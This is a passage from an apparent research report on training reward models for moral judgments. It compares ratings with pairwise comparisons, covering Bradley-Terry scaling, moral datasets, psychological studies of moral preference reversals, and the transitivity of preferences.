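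When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture distinctions that a five-point scale misses. For helpfulness they are probably right, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is clearer. The researchers also had a language model classify the reasons annotators wrote down, and 38% mentioned how well written an answer was, while about 20% mentioned how concise it was.

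The same sensitivity can cause problems for moral verdicts, because training puts a difference in prose between two acceptable letters on the same scale as the difference between honesty and fraud.

Suppose 95% of judges choose an acceptable letter over an unacceptable one when both are equally well written, 90% choose the more polished of two acceptable letters, and 90% choose the better formatted. The Bradley-Terry model would make acceptability worth ln 19, or 2.94 points, and polish and formatting worth ln 9, or 2.20 points, each. If the reward model adds these points up, an unacceptable letter with better prose and formatting beats a plain, honest one by 1.45 points. The model predicts that 81% of judges would prefer the unacceptable letter, even though no judge may ever have made such a choice. Enough direct comparisons between polished, fraudulent letters and plain, honest ones would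 correct the error. If the judges had instead chosen at random between acceptable letters, polish and formatting would be worth no points.

Wang and colleagues removed many close calls. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped the pair if the average rounded to zero, as it did for 22% of the data. This removed unreliable labels, but also the evidence that some answers are about equally good.

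Annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. This label comes closest to the verdict that both acts are unacceptable. Wang and colleagues also excluded these judgments, because the Bradley-Terry loss requires a preferred response. Annotators had no corresponding label for two excellent answers.

### What better comparisons can recover

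Personality researchers have studied how much forced choices can reveal. Job applicants who rate themselves can claim every virtue, so some tests ask which of two flattering statements describes them better, such as "I make friends easily" or "I finish what I start". Someone who is both sociable and diligent may give the same answer as someone who is neither.

Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, calculates when a test can tell such people apart. In his model, each statement has a loading λ between −1 and 1, which measures how strongly it reflects its trait. The information that one comparison gives about the average of a person's two traits is

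$$I(\text{average}) = \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}{2 - \lambda_1^2 - \lambda_2^2}.$$

If both loadings are 0.8, the information is zero. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 it is 0.06, and with 0.8 and −0.8 it is 3.56. A reversed statement, such as "I leave things unfinished", has a negative loading. A person who picks "I make friends easily" over that statement is probably high on both traits.

Bürkner proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, the best test pairs an ordinary statement with a reversed one in half of its comparisons. In an example with five traits and 20 comparisons, the typical error in a person's scores is 0.37 with this design and 0.73 with the best design that has no reversed statements. But applicants avoid unflattering statements whatever their personality, so these comparisons may reveal little in practice.

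Answers to a prompt resemble questionnaire statements with equal loadings. Adding a constant to the quality of every answer raises all their scores equally, so the difference between any two stays the same. Answers have no natural counterpart to a reversed statement, whose score would fall when the others rise.

Bürkner also finds that, under conditions he considers realistic for well-matched statements, a binary choice keeps only about 13% of the information in the underlying difference between two statements. A graded comparison with five levels of preference keeps 65%, and one with ten keeps 85%. With five levels, a test without reversed statements can reach a reliability above 0.8, which he considers acceptable for decisions about individuals. But the test needs 90 comparisons covering ten traits, some of them negatively correlated, and the statements must have high loadings, with a difference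 of about 0.2 between the loadings in each pair.

These percentages describe how precisely a comparison measures a difference. Even a perfect measurement of the difference between two answers wouldn't show how good either one is on its own. Asking annotators whether one letter is "slightly" or "much" better can therefore make the distances between scores more accurate, but it can't locate the cut-off.

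If developers need only a ranking, graded answers may not help. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can make the correct ranking easier to recover, because it removes noise along with the strength of the preference. This result applies to a simple method that averages the grades, whereas Bürkner assumes a statistical model that correctly describes how people use them. The two findings can therefore both be right, but neither approach provides a zero point.

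### Turning ratings into pairs

Some datasets contain information about level until their users convert them into pairs. A prominent example is UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different language models. GPT-4 scored every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. In 2023, Lewis Tunstall and colleagues turned these scores into pairs to train a chatbot called Zephyr. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. Researchers still use the paired version, for example in the large-scale experiments of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

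Suppose the four reference letters had average scores of 9, 8, 3 and 1 out of 10. The honest letter becomes the chosen answer, and the acceptable refusal has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one. If all four letters were dishonest and scored 3, 2, 2 and 1, the letter that scored 3 would become the chosen answer. The pair made from scores of 9 and 8 has the same form as the pair made from 3 and 2, and the other two answers to each prompt disappear.

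Averaging the scores for the four qualities also hides a low score on any one of them. A letter that scores 2 for honesty and 10 for everything else has an average of 8, so it beats a letter that scores 7 throughout. Anyone who wants to enforce a minimum standard of honesty has to do so before taking the average.

The conversion can also make weak evidence look definite. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores, and that people agreed with UltraFeedback's preferences only 59–68% of the time. Across several preference datasets, language models did better on almost all benchmarks when trained without the pairs that an independent reward model ranked in the opposite order.

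Converting ratings into pairs is still useful because some people rate more generously than others, and comparing two ratings from the same person cancels that difference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings and, following what they call standard practice, converted them into pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. They then trained a reward model with a loss that included a margin proportional to the gap between the two ratings, which preserved some information about the size of the gap. The reward model outperformed leading AI judges by up to 27% and matched scientists' preferences more closely than reviewers matched one another's.

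One of the study's main findings is that language models acting as judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. Pairs can't teach a reward model to be as harsh as the experts, because a scientist who found all five hypotheses worthless could produce the same pairs as one who found them all excellent. In moral ratings, apparent generosity may also reflect a lenient moral view, which converting the ratings to pairs would erase too.

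### Ratings and pairs on the same answers

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons, so they could test the two formats on the same prompts and answers. They trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how often each picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues used.

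| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Pairs, loss with a margin | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Pairs, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings, then pairs with the multiplied loss | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9% | 94.6% |

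Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter much whether the data are ratings or comparisons, as long as training takes the strength of preferences into account. Comparisons that people made directly improved a model already trained on ratings, from 93.0% to 93.7%. Ratings converted into comparisons did not, probably because they contain none of the finer distinctions that people notice when they compare. Converting ratings therefore loses the absolute rating without gaining the main advantage of direct comparisons.

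This benchmark does not test the cut-off, because adding 100 to every score would leave each accuracy in the table unchanged. The rating-trained model gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. But the researchers' best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. That model started as the rating-trained one, so it had a meaningful scale at first. Training on pairs, followed by a step that exaggerated the effect of this training, removed that scale.

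Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for discarding answers below a fixed threshold. They say pair-trained models can only select an answer by comparing it with others, for instance as the best of ten. Their experiment was about general helpfulness, and the dataset excluded unsafe content, so it doesn't show how the two formats would compare on moral judgments.

The reverse conversion, from labels on single answers to a ranking, seems to lose little accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers kept one random answer from each pair in an existing dataset, labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, and trained a reward model to predict the label. This model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers was only 3% lower than that of a Bradley-Terry model trained on the complete pairs.

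A model of this kind predicts σ(r) for a single answer, instead of σ(r_A − r_B) for two. Adding a constant to *r* changes the prediction, so the scale has a fixed zero, where both labels are equally likely. But in this experiment, a label of 1 meant only that an answer was preferred to the other one in its pair. The zero would be a moral cut-off only if people judged the answers one at a time.

### Moral datasets in both formats

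*Scruples* (2020) contains moral judgments in both formats. It has 32,766 real-life stories, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with readers' judgments of who was to blame. For a separate part of the dataset, annotators saw pairs of actions from these stories and chose the less ethical action in each pair. They always had to choose one, whereas readers judging a story could say that nobody was at fault.

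*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used 28,000 of these pairs to train Delphi, a system that makes moral judgments. The researchers reversed the labels so that they marked the more morally acceptable action instead of the less ethical one. In one pair, annotators had labeled "telling people to be quiet" less ethical than "saying thank you", though many people would see nothing wrong with the first. In a pair of two serious wrongs, the reversed label would mark one as more acceptable even though neither is acceptable.

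ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, uses different formats for different moral theories. Its tasks on everyday morality and duties use a verdict on each case, while its utilitarianism task uses judgments of which of two scenarios is more pleasant. The researchers fitted a utility score to those judgments with the same loss that reward models use. Pairwise comparison is a reasonable format for utilitarianism if, as Norcross argues, the theory only ranks outcomes.

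Several recent datasets keep the verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, drawn from the same kind of forum as *Scruples*. Each reader's comment contains a binary judgment, and the dataset also records the level of consensus, from an even split to unanimity. A post counts as unacceptable whether 55% or 99% of readers condemn it, but users of the data can see how contested the verdict is.

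*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests language models on MoralChoice, which combines verdicts with pairs. Each of its 1,367 scenarios offers two actions, and annotators marked whether each action violates any of ten rules of common morality. In the 680 most ambiguous scenarios, both actions break at least one rule. For example, someone must either respect or refuse a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Without the separate labels, a choice between two violations would look the same as a choice between right and wrong.

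In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive pairs from ratings. Three annotators rated each of 21,977 actions, shown with an image of the situation, from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable). To test whether AI models order the actions correctly, Park and colleagues keep only pairs whose average ratings differ by at least one point. This avoids testing models on differences that may be noise, but it can also exclude pairs that straddle a moral cut-off. For example, another of their tests counts an average below 2.5 as low acceptability, but a pair of actions averaging 2.33 and 2.67 is too close to qualify, even though only the first falls below that line. A pair rated 5 and 4 and a pair rated 2 and 1 both qualify, and they get the same kind of label, which records only which action rated higher. Since the dataset retains the ratings, its users can still tell these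 cases apart.

The zero point isn't necessarily hard to collect. Besides collecting forced choices, Zhang and colleagues had a language model label each of their 229 acts from −2 (extreme wrong) to +2 (extreme virtue), with 0 for neutral behavior. They told the model to treat the scale as absolute, so a minor wrong stayed at −1 even if it was the worst act in its batch. Three people who independently labeled the acts agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their median label matched the model's for 90% of the acts. Many of the acts were easy cases, including 80 added as examples of extreme virtue or wrongdoing, so agreement would probably be lower for acts near the cut-off.

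## Do people judge the same way when they rate acts and when they compare them?

So far, this report has described losses of information, assuming that a judge has the same opinion of an act whether it appears alone or beside another, and that a pair only records less of that opinion. This is a version of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ordering. A judge who rates an honest reference letter above an exaggerated one should also pick the honest letter when comparing the two. People don't always follow this principle. Around 1970, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Psychologists have since found similar reversals in moral judgment, although the act of choosing doesn't seem to be the main cause.

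### Judging acts alone and side by side

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, tested procedure invariance in six experiments with 719 participants. A poster by the same team, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives the designs and averages. The researchers wrote six pairs of stories in which someone kills one person to save others. In one story of each pair, the killing happens indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saves five people. In the other it is direct and violent, and saves 100. One group of participants rated only the indirect killings and another rated only the direct ones, which is separate evaluation. A third group saw both stories of each pair on the same page, which is joint evaluation. Higher numbers mean that participants thought the act more right:

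| | Direct killing, 100 saved | Indirect killing, 5 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The order reversed, but the difference of 0.09 is tiny beside the ratings' standard deviation of nearly 3. The statistical test (p = 0.01) shows that the gap between the two kinds of killing changed, but not that people who saw both stories thought direct killing was better. The safest conclusion is that a clear preference for indirect killing disappeared. Landy and colleagues also found the reversal when the same participants judged the stories in both ways.

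The usual explanation comes from Christopher Hsee, who proposed in 1996 that some features of an option are easy to judge alone while others need a comparison. Anyone can see that a violent killing is horrible, but it is harder to feel whether 100 is a large number of lives to save without a story about saving five to compare it with. In everyday life, people usually judge one act at a time, whereas pairwise preferences always require them to compare two. A reward model trained on comparisons may therefore give more weight to numbers, and less to how an act is done, than people's everyday verdicts would.

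### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Landy and colleagues compared three ways of asking people to evaluate the two killings jointly. In the choice task, participants said which killing was more morally right. In the rating task, they rated each killing. In the matching task, one of the two numbers of lives saved was missing, and participants filled in the number that would make the acts equally right. If someone writes that a direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, the answer implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than that indirect killing. The researchers can compare this implied preference with the answers in the other tasks.

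On average, participants' answers favored direct killing in 92% of pairs in the matching task and 60% in the choice task. In a separate experiment, the figures were 93% for matching and 53% for rating. The researchers then had 134 students do the matching task in one laboratory session and either the choice or the rating task in another, about two weeks apart. The gap between matching and the other two tasks appeared again within the same people.

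Choice and rating barely differed, at 54% and 52%. Each student did only one of the tasks, so this doesn't show that any one student would have given the same answers in both. But if choosing in itself pushed people toward saving the greater number, the students who chose should have favored direct killing noticeably more often than those who rated, and they didn't.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found much the same with less violent material. Participants judged which programs it was more ethical to fund for patients with an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one program saved more patients while the other spared them a symptom such as eczema or chronic depression. Across both projects, the average share of pairs in which people favored the option that saved more lives was as follows:

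| Experiment | Matching | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, different people in each task | 92–93% | 60% | 53% |
| Killings, 134 students over two sessions | 86% | 54% | 52% |
| Medical programs, 149 people, different people in each task | 85% | 57% | 62% |
| Medical programs, 138 students over two sessions | 59% | 46% | 42% |

The small differences between choice and rating in the medical experiments go in opposite directions. An equivalence test on each experiment ruled out a difference large enough for its sample to detect reliably, but did not rule out a small to medium one.

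Earlier studies reported reversals between choice and rating. Lemli and Landy point out that most of them had people choose between options side by side but rate them one at a time, so seeing the other option may have caused the reversals. In their third experiment, all 126 participants rated the programs, and only the number of programs on the page varied. People who saw two at once gave the more effective program in the eczema pair an average of 6.73 and the gentler one 5.27. People who saw one at a time gave them 5.88 and 5.86. About half of the original participants had failed a comprehension check, but including them left the results essentially the same. For AI developers, this means that collecting ratings doesn't guarantee separate evaluation, because annotators who see several answers to a prompt on one screen are still evaluating them jointly.

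Choices and ratings gave similar results among people who expressed a preference. People who rated could also give both programs the same score, but Lemli and Landy left those ties out of the analysis. People who chose had to pick a program even if they saw no difference, so their answers couldn't record ties. Participants also rated every program, on average, as at least somewhat ethical. Those who saw two programs together preferred the more effective one but on average found neither unacceptable.

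The averages don't show how often individuals changed their minds. The 138 students who judged medical programs twice favored different programs in the two sessions in 40–51% of their responses to each pair. In 24–33% of responses, they favored the program that saved more lives only in the matching task, and in 13–22% they favored it only in the other task. Some of these changes would probably have happened even if the task had stayed the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

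Matching has its own weakness, because it asks for a number, and someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify a direct killing has no natural way to say so. The same problem can affect verdicts on single acts. In another experiment on the poster, Landy and colleagues asked half of 100 participants whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50, and they said yes in 4.0 of six scenarios on average. The other half stated the minimum number of lives that would make the killing right, and their numbers implied a yes in 5.6 of the six. Neither group compared two acts, so verdicts also depend on how the question is asked. A developer who asked annotators to state a cut-off could get a more permissive one than their yes-or-no verdicts imply.

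The pattern extends to other kinds of moral question. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, asked 115 people which of the two killings they more strongly believed to be forbidden, permissible or required. For each category, matching reversed the preferences people expressed in choice and rating. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, report reversals in how much punishment people think a negligent person deserves.

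### When people would reject both acts

Pairs of killings raise a further problem, because many people would refuse to do either. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, studied this with two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill several workers. In the "divert" version, flipping a switch sends the boxcar down a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" version, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, which kills him but saves five. The researchers asked 300 people what they would do:

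| What participants saw | Divert | Drop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert version alone | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Drop version alone | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both, with time to flip one switch | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

In a second experiment, people who had seen both versions said what they would do if their first choice were no longer available. Of the 62 who had at first refused to flip either switch, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. With these second choices counted, about 65% of participants favored dropping the man and about a third favored diverting the boxcar. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score dropping the man about 0.7 higher than diverting the boxcar. Yet most people who saw the drop version alone refused to act, and most who saw the divert version alone were willing to. The forced choice reverses the order that the separate answers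 suggest, and it does not record which people wanted to do neither.

The same reversal appeared in ratings, but it was weaker. People who saw only one version rated diverting 6.04 and dropping 5.00 on average, on a ten-point scale. People who saw both versions rated which was more moral on a scale from −5 to 5, and their average answer was 0.45 points toward dropping.

Showing both versions together also changed the facts, so these experiments are not a clean test of procedure invariance. Participants imagined standing between two tracks, able to save only one group. If they diverted one boxcar, the other would still kill five people, making six deaths. Dropping the man would leave four people dead, and doing nothing would leave eight. Someone can, without contradicting themselves, think it right to divert a boxcar to save three people but wrong to do so when it means abandoning five. The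 killings in the stories by Landy and colleagues were not alternatives in this way.

Comparisons also weaken the influence of moral rules on judgments about public policy. In research of this kind, opening a dam might kill two species of fish downstream but save 20 upstream. Some people hold that killing fish is wrong however great the benefit, which psychologists call a protected value. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked people about decisions to cause harm to prevent a greater harm, and decisions to let the greater harm happen. When participants judged a decision to cause harm on its own, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed a rule against it. When they judged both decisions side by side, their approval depended on the total amount of harm and no longer on whether someone had caused or allowed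 it.

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when they see only one act. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and asked whether it was acceptable to harm a few people to help more, and whether they would do it. On average, students called the act acceptable 43% of the time but said they would do it 51% of the time. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, the order reversed, and 38% called it acceptable while 30% said they would do it. This matters for preference data because annotators often answer a question about what they want. The instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for instance, asked which answer people would prefer to receive. For a morally loaded request, that could differ from the answer they find more acceptable.

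### Does comparison hide a rule or correct a mistake?

Suppose people condemn a direct killing when they judge it alone but prefer it when they see how many more lives it saves. A deontologist can say that they hold a rule against such killings and the comparison drew their attention away from it. A reward model trained on their comparisons would then fail to learn a rule they hold. A utilitarian can say that they overlooked the numbers at first and would disown their original verdict. The comparisons would then be the better training data. Bartels quotes philosophers on both sides. R. M. Hare was prepared to bet that people would accept the utilitarian answer on reflection, especially in more realistic examples. Alan Donagan wrote that common morality is outraged by the idea that one must always choose the lesser of two evils.

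The best evidence that comparison corrects mistakes comes from *Fallible but improvable*, a study for a 2026 conference. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases, one case at a time. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people rated them differently in 62% of the pairs. When they judged the cases again, those who now saw each pair on one screen reduced their inconsistency by 38% on average, compared with 23% for those who again saw one case at a time. The difference between these two groups, which included 861 people, was highly significant. A third group also saw their original answers and had to say whether they were consistent. They reduced their inconsistency by 48%, which was not reliably more than the 38% reduction from seeing the pairs on one screen.

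People evidently want to treat like cases alike, and seeing the cases together helps them do so. But participants left a quarter of their inconsistencies unchanged even when both cases were on the screen. The result also applies only to cases that really are alike, and deontologists and utilitarians disagree about whether a direct killing that saves 100 is morally like an indirect one that saves five. And a person can become consistent by changing either answer, so greater consistency doesn't show that the new verdicts are better.

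Differences in thinking style weakly support the same view. In both projects, people who said they trusted their intuitions were more prone to reversals between matching and the other tasks. Lemli and Landy also found fewer reversals among people who did well on reasoning problems, though the earlier experiments on killing found no such link. The correlations were about 0.25 or smaller, so each explains at most about 6% of the variation.

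The trolley experiments give some support to both sides. More people refused to act when they saw the two versions together than refused to divert the boxcar when they saw that version alone, as if the drop version had reminded them of a rule against killing. So joint evaluation did not simply make people more utilitarian. It weakened the judgment that one may cause a death as a side effect but may not use someone's death as a means. Many philosophers defend this distinction, but few people can state it when asked to explain their verdicts. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that joint evaluation leads people to rely on principles they can put into words. If so, comparison favors rules that are easy to state, which aren't always the rules that people hold or the ones that are correct.

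*More Utilitarian or Less Deontological?* tries to separate the influence of rules from that of consequences. It uses some pairs in which both favor the same act and others in which they conflict, then estimates from people's answers how strongly each affects their judgment. Matching, in which people fill in a number, made them more sensitive to consequences than choice or rating did, but did not affect their sensitivity to rules.

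People may also have no settled opinion for either format to measure. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment, from whatever the task brings to mind. Ratings of AI answers show similar instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same annotator scored an identical answer differently. One annotator gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 another time. When answers involved values, the paper classified most of the inconsistencies as constructed preferences, where several legitimate ways of judging the answer conflict.

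If a judgment depends on the format in this way, a developer who picks a format is partly deciding which moral considerations will count. The problem is probably smaller for familiar questions, since Lemli and Landy note that preferences are more stable when people have made the same judgment many times before. The format probably matters less for judgments about lying in a job application, which most people already have a view on, than for judgments about dropping a man through a trapdoor, which few have ever had to make.

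### The case for comparison

Ratings aren't necessarily the better measure. In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson argue that people judge one another more accurately when they compare. They reviewed research on job performance, attitudes and personality traits, in which psychologists had nearly always used absolute ratings. In studies that tested both methods, comparative ratings were more valid. Goffin and Olson suggest that people may have evolved to be better at comparing others than at placing them on an abstract scale.

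Goffin and Olson's argument applies only partly to moral verdicts. A company can check a manager's opinion of a salesperson against sales figures, but there is no similar record of how wrong an act was. The comparative ratings they favor also record how far a person stands above or below others, which a forced choice does not.

Where no outside standard exists, researchers can still check whether judges agree with one another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this with experts who judged aesthetic quality. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. The experts also used the five-point rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings each gave at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove such differences,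 including any that arise because some experts have stricter standards than others.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Researchers have also checked whether ratings and comparisons agree in the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same chatbot answers, from people and from GPT-3.5, then a widely used language model. Judges rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons, using 500 pairs for the human judges and 42,000 for GPT-3.5. They report that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements were mild:

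| Result for the same pair of answers | Human judges | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Giving two answers the same rating and then preferring one of them isn't a contradiction, but *TrustJudge* (2025), which proposes a formal measure of such conflicts in AI judges, counts it as an inconsistency. Outright reversals, where the two formats produce opposite winners, are more serious. When both formats produced a winner, 34% of cases were reversals for the human judges and 38% for GPT-3.5. Reversals look rare in the table only because there were so many ties.

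Not all of these reversals come from the change of format. A fourth person who compared pairs that three others had already judged agreed with the majority only 63% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half an agreement. The conflicts occurred mainly between answers of similar quality. But some had a recognizable cause. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the dense answer marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

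The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 sampled answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. Evaluating by comparison may therefore favor reward models trained on comparisons.

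*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight language models as judges. Each pair of answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, but one answer was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models had to judge only whether the answers followed the instructions. When they scored the answers one at a time, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they could call a tie but did so in only 2–7% of cases.

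In a second test, the researchers took ordinary pairs of answers and rewrote the one a judge had liked less, adding one of the same three features. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. Nobody had established which answers were really better, so the test measured how often the judge's preference changed, not whether it was accurate. Still, the result suggests how an unacceptable answer could win a comparison. For example, if an exaggerated reference letter sounds more confident than an honest one, a judge may notice the tone more when the letters are side by side.

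Separate scores are also steadier partly because they are crude. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges often gave tied scores to answers of different quality. Even so, when a judge scored the same answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from the most common score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and the comparisons recovered quality differences that the ties had hidden.

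These results are compatible because the studies compared different kinds of answers. Tripathi and colleagues had made their answers equal on the quality that mattered, so a tie was correct and picking a winner was a mistake. The answers that GPT-5 judged often differed in quality, so a tie often missed a real difference. Moral verdicts can involve both situations at once. An honest letter and a polite refusal may be equally acceptable but not equally useful, so a judge of acceptability should call a tie and a judge of helpfulness should pick a winner.

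*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes earlier research on the trade-off between comparing answers and scoring them one at a time. AI judges agree more with people when they compare answers, but comparison makes both human and AI judges more easily swayed by an answer's length and tone. Individual scoring is easier to fool with text written to get a high score.

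*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that researchers have made too much of inconsistent AI judges, because most inconsistencies involve answers of nearly equal quality, and misjudging those pairs does little damage to an overall ranking. This is reassuring for a developer choosing the best of several chatbots, but less so for moral verdicts, where two letters of nearly equal quality can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Confusing them then means accepting a letter that should have failed.

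## Are moral preferences transitive enough for a single score?

Always asking for side-by-side comparisons avoids reversals caused by changing how the question is asked, but the comparisons must still be consistent with one another. Suppose judges comparing three answers to a moral question prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Preferences that never form a cycle like this are called transitive.

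The Bradley-Terry model treats the log-odds of each preference as a difference between two scores. Around a loop, those differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

The judges' log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for each pair, so they add up to about 2.5 instead of 0. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the judges had a clear preference in each one.

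The result is arguably worse when some pairs are compared more often than others, because the ranking then depends on which pair the developers happened to collect most often. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fitted scores are about 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. The model then ranks A above C and C above B, although 70% of choices between A and C favored C, and 70% of those between B and C favored B.

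### The cycle test

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, if the comparisons connect all the answers and no pair is unanimous, scores that reproduce every percentage exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. This test is much stricter than checking for circular majorities, because data can fail it even when the majorities form a consistent order.

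Xing gives a numerical example that fits the reference letters. Raters find it easy to compare the exaggerated letter with the one that invents credentials, because the two are identical except for a made-up degree. The honest letter is worded quite differently, so raters who compare it with either of the others have to read closely to notice what is wrong, and many don't. Most raters still choose the better letter in every pair:

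| Comparison | Share choosing the first letter | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or exaggerated | 60% | 47% |
| Honest or invented credentials | 60% | 73% |
| Exaggerated or invented credentials | 88% | 75% |

When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by the sum of their win rates. The honest letter has 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and the exaggerated letter has 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28. The exaggerated letter scores highest because it wins 88% of its comparisons with an obviously worse near-copy, even though a majority preferred the honest letter to each of the other two.

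In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value or because an important difference is hidden. Both cases produce a split near 50%, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a small difference in quality. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the percentages more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

Scores can pass the cycle test without measuring moral quality. If raters consistently favor concise answers, that bias adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, depending on its length. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the model fits perfectly while rewarding brevity.

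Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, address the same question by looking at how developers build a dataset. If a developer draws chosen answers from one pool and rejected answers independently from another, a Bradley-Terry model always fits. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between its share of the chosen pool and its share of the rejected pool. An answer that makes up 20% of the chosen pool and 5% of the rejected pool scores ln 4, or about 1.39. When no set of scores fits, training finds the scores whose predicted preference rates are closest to the real ones on average, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

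Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can construct data that fit the model, for instance by using one system to write good answers and another to write bad ones. Such a dataset has no cycles, whatever people think, and neither do pairs converted from a single set of ratings. To learn whether moral preferences are transitive, researchers have to ask people directly.

### Tversky's gambles

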